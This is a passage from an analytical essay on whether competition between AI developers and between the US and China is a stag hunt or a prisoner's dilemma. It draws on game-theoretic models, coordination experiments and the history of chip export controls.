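- There is at least a 2.5% chance that the other side will arm regardless. With that much risk, any government whose cost is below about 0.45 should arm too. That covers 5.6% of governments.
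- The chance that the other side will arm is therefore at least 5.6%. This is enough to persuade governments with costs up to about 0.75, or 9.3% of them.
- At 9.3%, the next group joins in, which takes the share to 14%. It then goes to 20%, 26%, 35%, 45%, 58%, 73%, 92% and finally 100%.

Every government arms, although 39 out of 40 would have been happy not to if they could have counted on the other side to hold back too. The same process would lead every government to arm even if only one in a million were committed to racing, but it would take more steps.

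But the chain reaction continues only if enough governments join at every stage. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is below c, and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, then F(c) × d has to be at least c at every cost c. Suppose instead that one government in 40 would still always arm, but all the others had costs between 4 and 8. Even a government with a cost of 4 would arm only if it saw at least a 39% chance that the other side would. The chance of facing a committed racer is only 2.5%, so no other government has to arm. The governments could still all arm out of mutual suspicion, but peace is now possible.

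For AI, this means it matters whether some rival would race regardless, and just as much how many others are nearly that keen, because those others would pass the fear on. The fear also has to be mutual. The spiral couldn't start if everyone knew one side's true preferences and that side wasn't a committed racer.

### Why talk might help

In this model, talk can stop much of the spiral, even though it is cheap talk, which binds no one and has no direct effect on payoffs. The reason isn't obvious, because every government wants the other to stay unarmed, even if it plans to arm itself. They might all be expected to claim to be peaceful, and then nobody would learn anything from the claims.

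Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which each government does reveal something by announcing that it is either a hawk or a dove. Ordinary governments truthfully say "dove". The toughest also say "dove", because they want to arm against a rival that isn't arming. Governments in between, which are fairly keen to arm but not committed to it, say "hawk" because they care most about doing the same as the other side, and a hawkish announcement settles what both will do. If both say "hawk", neither arms, but if only one says it, both arm.

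When two governments both say "dove", each can rule out that the other is one of the fairly tough ones. This leaves a gap like the one between the committed racers and everyone else in the last example. The toughest governments will still arm, but there are now too few governments only slightly tougher than the ordinary ones to spread the fear, so the ordinary ones can hold back.

With the numbers used above, where silence leads to an arms race every time, talk leads to neither side arming about 53% of the time. If only one government in 400 were a committed racer, that figure would be about 79%, and it approaches 100% as committed racers become rarer still. But with talk, a trusting government sometimes holds back while the other side arms. In the one-in-40 case, this happens about a quarter of the time. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a false dove is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement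 with Britain in 1935 that he didn't intend to keep.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that this helpful equilibrium exists, but they don't show that governments will reach it, and there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what the other says. The model also treats each country as a single person, though Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that extremists on either side might want to stir up tension. Talk would not help in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, because both sides would arm even if they believed each other.

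### What people do in the laboratory

Some of the best-known evidence on these games comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (1990) by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. They put students at Texas A&M University into groups of 14 to 16 and asked each student to choose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort level in the group, minus 10 cents times their own level. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. The experimenters announced the lowest choice after each round.

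In this experiment, high effort represents restraint because it is worthwhile only if everyone else chooses it too. Crawford (1991) reports in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that the students' choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% were choosing the lowest effort level. In all seven groups, at least one student chose it in every round after the third.

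The students had understood the rules. When some of the groups next played a version in which high effort cost nothing, 84% chose 7 in the first round, and 96% did by the fifth. After the experimenters brought back the original payoffs, 84% of these students were choosing the lowest number within five rounds.

The experimenters then divided some of the same students into pairs, with the same payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Among those who got a new partner each time, effort showed no clear trend. So having few players wasn't enough by itself to produce high effort. It seems to have helped that students who kept the same partner could build up a history with one person, whose next choice might depend on their own.

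Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several experiments of this kind. The table shows where the groups stood in the fifth round.

| Players per group | Number of groups | All players at 7 | At least one player at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (same partner) | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
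| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The threshold calculation explains much of this. If players consider only levels 1 and 7, choosing 7 makes sense when there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose it. A player in a pair therefore needs to be at least 50% confident that the other person will choose 7, while a player in a group of 16 needs to be about 95% confident in each of 15 strangers. Crawford observes that most people seem to think high effort is a good bet in small groups but not in large ones, and that these beliefs are self-confirming.

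The 16-player game is an extreme case because a single cautious person is enough to spoil it. Two-player tests better show whether people follow risk dominance. Dal Bó and colleagues had students at Brown University play 16 different stag hunts at once, over 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In the one with the same 2/3 threshold as the developers' game, 44% of the students cooperated in the first round and 10% in the last.

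That fits the theory well, but other results in the same paper don't. Students cooperated much more when they played one game at a time instead of 16, and in a game with a threshold of about 62%, cooperation rose with experience even though the theory favours non-cooperation. The economists also pooled eight earlier studies and found that in some sessions where cooperation wasn't risk-dominant, everyone was cooperating by the eighth round, while in others nobody was. On average, people cooperated more when cooperation required less trust, but risk dominance didn't determine what any particular group would do.

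In a game with a threshold of about 43%, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another, even though the payoffs and instructions were the same and the students came from the same university. The groups started out differently or had different luck in the early rounds, and then apparently learned to expect more of what they had seen.

### What laboratory games leave out

In these studies, experimenters choose the payoffs and tell participants what they are. The results can therefore show that expectations determine the outcome of a stag hunt, but not that AI developers are in one. A real company has to guess how much its rivals value safety, and may guess wrong.

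The stakes were also tiny. A Texas student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, and trusting the wrong people cost at most 60 cents a round. A developer that holds back alone might lose its best staff or its investors, which could make it less willing to trust others than the students were. It may also have fewer than ten rounds to learn from. But it has much to gain from avoiding a dangerous race, and it can hire people to think about how to do that.

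Weber points out that companies and communities far bigger than the laboratory groups of 16 manage to coordinate, and suggests this is partly because they started small and grew. Frontier developers are closer in number to the small groups in the table than to the large ones, and their leaders, unlike the students, know each other and can talk. But the developers differ in size and in how advanced they are, whereas the students were all in the same position.

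The order of moves may matter most. The students chose at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do. If one developer in the original example went first and the other could see its choice, the problem would disappear. The second would respond to restraint with restraint, because that pays 4 and racing pays 3, and the first could count on this. Real developers see some of each other's moves, but mostly not the ones that would help here. A company announces a new model or data centre, but it decides in private to train more slowly, and its rivals may have to take its word for it.

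## Do the payoffs of AI force a race whatever anyone believes?

Many people who think a race is unavoidable believe that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, not a stag hunt. They think reaching advanced AI first is worth so much that a developer will race almost regardless of what it expects its rivals to do.

### The case that the payoffs are enough

The potential payoffs are large. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American think tank RAND, cites a 2023 estimate that AI could be worth up to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. On the military side, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt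 and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could upset the balance of power between states and make war between them more likely.

In the RAND model, two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep to a baseline pace or go faster and spend less on reducing risks. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one races, the slower one's chance drops to x. If either country races, both also lose c, which covers the harm from misuse, war and loss of control.

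Racing alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this increase is more than c, and a stag hunt if it is less. With made-up values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 25% for x, racing alone raises the expected prize by 2, and each country's payoffs are as follows.

| | Cost of 1 | Cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| Racing alone | 7 | 5 |
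| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| Restraining alone | 3 | 1 |

If the cost c is 1, racing is better whatever the other country does. If c is 3, restraint is better for a country that is at least two-thirds sure the other will also show restraint. In the stag hunt, the required confidence is the gain from racing alone divided by c, so it falls to one half when c is 4.

Abraham and colleagues work out the dividing line, but they don't estimate how often realistic values would fall on either side of it. The title of their report describes only one of its two results. In their model, racing is always the best reply to a racer, because everyone suffers the full harm as soon as one country races, and a second racer adds no danger. They acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. If the extra danger were large enough, restraint could be the better choice even against a racer.

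In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a bleaker conclusion about companies. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

This can be rational, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a company, but there is a 20% chance that the winner loses control of its AI, which would mean a loss of 100 for every company. Winning then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. Dropping out and watching a rival win has an expected value of −20, because the company faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school,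 that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

This is probably the best argument for the payoff view, since it explains how people who fear AI could sensibly build it. But it doesn't show that rivals are unresponsive. With only two companies in the example, each would stop if it were sure the other had, because no AI is worth 0 and winning is worth −12. In the economists' own model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower can get its competitors to slow down too.

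Two other models give broadly similar results. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a disaster would hit everyone while the winner would take almost all of the prize, and finds that competitors always deploy AGI earlier than would be best for everyone collectively. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes more likely only when Root adds existential and other large-scale risks that build up over time.

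The models with more hopeful results use much the same mathematics, but with different assumptions about how bad and how likely a loss of control would be, how decisive a lead would be, how much restraint would improve safety, and whether anyone could observe that restraint.

### The danger of winning

The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the value of winning with the harm from losing control. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If either builds it, it escapes control with probability q, and everyone loses D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. If one side holds back, the other can expect (1 − q)W − qD from building, so building is better than holding back only if q is below W/(W + D).

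This threshold is 50% if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That holds only if doom is no worse than winning is good. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may well be in a stag hunt.

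A stag hunt doesn't guarantee restraint, however. At the threshold, a side would have to be certain that its rival was holding back. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side must be 63% sure of this when the risk is 15%, and 44% sure when it is 20%. The post correctly notes that a greater fear of losing never turns this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the trust required. If losing were twice as bad as winning is good, the figure at 20% risk would rise from 44% to 55%.

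The result also depends on whose payoffs count. One reader replied that for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thinks that way may value winning much more than a government would. The post's author thought this might apply to the heads of AI labs, though not to most officials.

### How decisive a lead would be

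The case for racing usually depends on something like what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that anyone who fell months behind might never catch up.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and conclude that this is a reason not to race. A lead could be decisive only if AI improved too abruptly for rivals to keep up and could overcome their nuclear deterrent. But such abrupt improvement would leave very little time to work out how to control the system. Rivals who saw it coming might attack the data centres first. Even a successful project would give a few people enormous power over their own country.

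They therefore give each state 10 if both restrain, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these numbers, a state will hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that the other will. This result depends mostly on the 2 for racing alone. Anyone who thought a lone racer would probably win safely might put that payoff above 10, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

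In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead question whether a lead would be decisive. They start with the racers' own prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the dangers, which leaves the dilemma in place. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because rivals could steal the leader's models, train their own on its outputs or sabotage its data centres.

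They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only barely true, because a country that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 3 either way, and one with the slightest doubt still does better by racing. Their case therefore also requires that a country's restraint make its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival would race with a probability of 60% if the country raced, but only 20% if it visibly held back. Racing would then be worth 1.8 on average and restraint 2.4. Whether restraint is the better choice depends on how responsive the rival is, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

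History gives some reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. He adds that an AI might be able to wreck civilisation but not to give one country lasting control over the others. In that case, most of the danger of racing would remain, but winning would be worth much less. But none of those wars involved a technology that could speed up its own improvement, so they can't rule out a decisive lead in AI.

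### What restraint would buy

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose whether to race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance that the winner loses control and that pausing removes that chance altogether. A country that pauses while the other races is less likely to win, but if both pause, one of them still wins safely.

The best choice depends on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. For two equally capable countries, the formulas give these thresholds for the harm from losing control, as multiples of the value of a safe win.

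| Conditions | Race regardless | Do what the other does | Pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30%, low uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence favours restraint, because a country that cuts corners can't be sure that doing so will win the race. A smaller advantage for the winner also favours restraint.

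When one country is well ahead, the best choice may differ for the two countries. Under the conditions in the top row, a leader with an 88% chance of winning should pause whatever its rival does if losing control is at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The country behind should keep racing until losing control is 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between those values, the claim that rivals won't respond is true of the country behind, but the leader should still pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency in a laboratory game.

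The assumption of a perfectly safe pause is generous. If researchers didn't know how to use the extra time, a pause would leave some of the danger in place and the thresholds would rise. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to examine the inputs closely.

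*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed over time while safety research gradually raises the level of AI they can build safely. In one equilibrium, companies with equally advanced AI both pause if they are slightly above the safe level but race if they are far above it. One likely reason is that each further advance adds no more danger than the last, and perhaps less, so a company already far above the safe level has less to gain by stopping. If this is right, restraint may be easier to arrange early than late.

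Pacing, which means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up, is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the danger is greater and companies are more patient. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself, so companies may still race when pacing is possible.

### Whether anyone could see it

Rivals have no reason to respond to restraint they can't see. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a version of their game with many rounds, in which each country threatens to race for good once the other races. That threat can sustain restraint if AGI probably won't arrive in the next few rounds and joint restraint earns more along the way than a joint race,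 but only if each country can detect a breach.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this. They expect that a superintelligence project would need so much energy, equipment and staff that a rival would notice it, and that it would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. However, *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance AI without giant data centres, which would make a secret project easier to hide.

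### Payoffs are estimates too

Nobody has measured the chance of losing control of superintelligence or the value of getting it first. Governments and companies have to act on estimates, so a change in their beliefs about the danger can change which game they are in. In the RAND example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if both countries raise their estimate of the cost from 1 to 3, even if the technology stays the same.

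In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop the technology, which it considers equally bad whether or not China controls the system. So it goes ahead. With the same values, it would hold back if it put its own chance of losing control at 25%, or if it thought its restraint would cut the chance of China going ahead to 5%.

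Only the estimate about China can fulfil itself, because only it is about what people will choose to do. If the United States believes that China will go ahead, it may act in ways that make China go ahead. The payoff view can therefore be right that the stakes determine the game, even if a self-fulfilling belief about rivals determines the outcome.

If only one side changes its mind about the danger, that may not be enough to prevent a race. Suppose one country in the RAND example puts the cost at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried country will race regardless, and the more worried one will race too if it knows this. This is why Abraham and colleagues want the two governments to have common knowledge of the risks, as well as a way to check on each other.

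Military deterrence also depends on beliefs. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. If the threat were credible, a state would gain much less by racing alone. *Against racing to AGI* replies that the threat would deter only governments that already expected their rivals to carry it out, and that a misunderstanding could lead to war.

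People can't adopt whatever estimate of the danger is convenient, and those who profit from racing may be too quick to accept a low one. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived danger is rising, but these are weak signs of what a government would give up to avoid it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI based on their paper, concedes that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

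### Profits arrive before disasters

A supporter of the payoff view can accept all this and reply that the disaster is hypothetical, while AI already brings in revenue every month. The RAND model with many rounds gives this reply some support, because countries in it also earn money from ordinary AI products until AGI arrives. Suppose each country in the earlier stag hunt, with its cost of 3, keeps the same pace throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, racing against a restrained rival is better than joint restraint as long as it earns about 0.11 more per round. If the chance is 50%, the extra has to be more than 1.

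A small but steady profit can therefore outweigh a serious danger that seems far off. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* have a similar pattern. In each round, unsafe development earns a player more whatever the other player does. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each before allowing for the risk of losing everything. If that risk is above about 13%, both would do better to always be safe, although the unsafe choice still looks better in every round.

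Politicians have short-term rewards too. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single player, but they acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A leader could understand the danger and still leave it to a successor.

Still, whether a company has to race depends on how much more it earns by hurrying than by slowing down, and its total revenue is little guide to that. During a slowdown, it can keep selling its existing models, and it needn't lose customers to its rivals if they slow down too. It may lose some investment, but that depends partly on what investors expect. Immediate profits are therefore a strong reason for a company not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason to refuse a joint slowdown.

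### Behaviour that would separate the two accounts

The most obvious test is whether rivals ease off when one developer visibly slows down. Researchers could look for this, for example, after AI leaders' calls for a slowdown in September 2026. But if a rival did ease off, that would disprove only the strictest version of the payoff view, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also predict that firms will respond to a credible commitment.

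A temporary slowdown would be more revealing. Suppose governments required all frontier developers to slow down for six months and then lifted the rule. If the developers stayed slow with the same profits and risks as before, expectations would be the natural explanation, since each had now seen the others hold back. If they went straight back to racing, that would only slightly favour the payoff view, because the Texas students also went back to the lowest effort within a few rounds of the original payoffs returning, even though high effort could have lasted in their game.

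The kind of agreement that developers will accept is also evidence of which game they are in. In a stag hunt, a company mainly needs to know that the others are complying, so inspections might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would be tempted to cheat even if it trusted the others to comply, so the agreement would also need penalties. General calls for regulation fit either account. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, companies may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals.

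A company's behavior when it has a comfortable lead can also show how much its rivals affect its pace. If it has been hurrying only because of them, it would likely use some of the lead for testing. If it goes just as fast with nobody close behind, it probably has other reasons, such as revenue or a wish to have the technology sooner.

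## Did talk of an AI race with China come before the race?

People who think that expectations are creating an AI race usually have the United States and China in mind. Warnings about this began almost as soon as people started talking about a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of race rhetoric alongside those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, adds that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes research groups and companies less likely to cooperate or even talk. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't think the rhetoric was baseless. Companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

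By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, had gone further. He argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (quoted at length in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025) that the story of a US-China race for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race requires at least two sides trying to win, and he found that almost nobody outside the West was promoting the stronger versions of the story. Many of the people promoting it stood to gain from investment or looser regulation. He wrote that the real race to AGI was between companies based mostly in the United States.

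He accepts that the countries are rivals, and in an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, call competition between them inevitable for now. Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "race" for two contests. The first is an ordinary rivalry for industrial and military advantage, and the second is a sprint to AGI that would supposedly give the winner lasting dominance. Talk came before action in one contest and after it in the other.

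### From China's plan to the chip controls

In the ordinary rivalry over AI, China announced its ambitions before the American alarm began. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces American fears of losing the race back to this plan. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) notes that in 2019 the White House released its American AI Initiative and the Department of Defense released an AI strategy. To the extent that these policies were a response to China, they were a response to its stated intentions.

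The talk of a sprint to AGI started differently. Also in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public money, saying OpenAI had to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still saw no sign of a major Chinese investment in such a project.

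The first big American move against China's AI industry came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The year before, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had recommended tighter controls on the equipment and warned that China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern all Americans.

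The controls were also a response to predictions about what China might do if it reached AGI first. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers had at first worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, but came to focus on China. It is hard to tell how much this influenced the controls in 2022, because they came a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer reports that senior officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Ordinary military worries might have been enough to lead to the same rules.

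### Chips for chips

China retaliated by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which Western talk of a winner-take-all contest pushes China to speed up, and China's efforts then make the West feel justified. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of controls and countermeasures a "snowball effect".

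But Werner's examples are all responses to trade restrictions rather than to talk. A government that loses access to important components has good reason to make its own, whatever it thinks about AGI. China had also started doing this before the controls. The 2024 fund was its third, after ones in 2014 and 2019.

The belief could still fulfil itself indirectly. American officials fear that China will win a race, so they cut off its supply of chips. China responds to the cutoff by building up its chip industry faster than it otherwise would have, and Americans then point to the new factories, which are real, as proof that China is racing.

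In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. China had no known programme of this sort, so the commission was trying to get ahead of one it expected rather than match an existing one.

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to alarm Washington. Donald Trump took office the same day and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 was a real achievement, but it can hardly have caused a decision made on the day it came out. Sacks was using it to defend something the government had already done. At a hearing in May, senators from both parties talked about beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible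 regulation that does not slow us down", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records.

The Trump administration's actions don't fully match its talk of a race. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". But it also decided to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, which upset Washington's national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently been racing either.

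Sacks would disagree. To him, winning means the world runs on American technology, so he would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to develop its own. Dario Amodei, who wants the democracies to reach powerful AI first, called selling the chips "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Both men want America to win, but they disagree about whether selling chips helps.

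China's reaction to the H20 decision is the closest thing in these years to a test of whether American restrictions were its only reason for making its own chips. If they were, China should have slowed that effort once Nvidia could sell to it again. Instead, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia within weeks to explain a suspected hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied. In an August 2025 analysis, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected China to bar the chips from government and defence purchases and push harder for self-sufficiency.

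That counts somewhat against the view that China was only reacting. But China may still have been reacting, because it had already lost its supply once and could lose it again. It also had little reason to see the offer as restraint when the government making it was promising to win.

In April 2026 American regulators tightened the rules for electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested. Zhang (2026) describes the two governments as signaling their positions before a summit between their leaders. The timing suggests that they were bargaining more than responding to anything either side had just said or done about AGI.

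### China's stated aims

China's published plans suggest that it has not been racing to build AGI all along, and so that American talk of a race was not simply an accurate forecast. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its main aims are to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that commits it to very little. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies and didn't belong to one winner. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

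Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to pursue AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that AGI is now Alibaba's primary objective. But these companies spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Low spending is weak evidence that China has little interest in AGI, because the chip controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. According to a debater quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips. The Chinese government has also announced a 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics.

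Official statements may not reveal what China is actually doing. China's AI action plan, also released in July 2025, emphasizes international cooperation. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* attributes this to a mixture of genuine belief and diplomatic strategy. A country that is behind has an obvious reason to call for cooperation, and a government with a secret AGI project wouldn't disclose it in a Five-Year Plan. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't obviously racing "in public".

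Much of the case that China isn't racing also comes from one researcher, Ó hÉigeartaigh. He co-wrote the Wire China article and the paper behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues quote his chapter in support of their view. But Transformer also quotes several other China specialists who agree with him, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In contrast, the historian Niall Ferguson, in a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

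Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to compete. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI set the global standard for open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that this led American companies, including OpenAI, to change how they release models. A company that is losing users to a free Chinese model has a reason to respond, whatever it believes about world domination.

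American companies have usually justified their speed by pointing to China. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is mostly trying to get AI into factories and hospitals, that excuse is weaker. It might become stronger if China's leaders changed their minds about AGI, and American talk of a race could help persuade them.

### Does the talk reach China?

In June 2026 Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays on this worry. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind it and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, accepts that nations will compete over AI. But she objects to calling the competition an arms race, which she describes as "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). She argues that leaders who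 think they are in a life-or-death race will refuse to slow down or to help anyone else speed up, because nobody knows where the finish line is.

Not all the contributors share her emphasis. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns that middle powers can lose influence if they are complacent about new technology. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues that domestic pressures can drive states into competitions as much as any real need does. His point fits the American evidence well. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. The software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI both called for more military spending on AI to counter China, and won large defence contracts. People with those incentives might have talked about a race whatever China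 did, and whether or not they believed there was one.

The essays explain how talk could cause a race, but they offer little evidence that Chinese leaders have responded to it. The most direct evidence is an anecdote. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American action plan came out, and a Chinese participant remarked that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In this case, the wording itself weakened the Chinese advocates of caution. But this is a single remark, and the wording may not have changed Chinese policy.

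The evidence for self-fulfilment is weaker than the warnings suggest. Americans were talking about a Chinese sprint to AGI years before there was any public sign of one, but by spring 2026 the Chinese state still hadn't visibly started, so that prophecy had not come true. The ordinary rivalry is real, but China's ambitions came before the American alarm. The strongest case for self-fulfilment is the dispute over chips, where American fears contributed to export controls and the controls gave China another reason to make its own chips. But China was already paying for a chip industry, and nobody knows how much slower its progress would have been if the United States had kept selling to it.

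The order of events can't settle that, or show whether Chinese leaders are holding back by choice or for lack of chips. Records of their private discussions would help a lot. Historians have such records for parts of the Cold War, when American officials also had to guess what a secretive rival was building.

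## Were earlier arms races built on mistaken beliefs about the rival?

American experts twice rushed to build powerful weapons, first the atomic bomb and then the long-range missile, because they believed a dictatorship was ahead of them. Both times, the dictatorship had decided against a crash programme of its own. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, recounts both cases in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) as a warning to people who worry about AI. He fears that they will one day support a crash programme to build AGI because they think a rival has such a programme, and learn too late that they were wrong.

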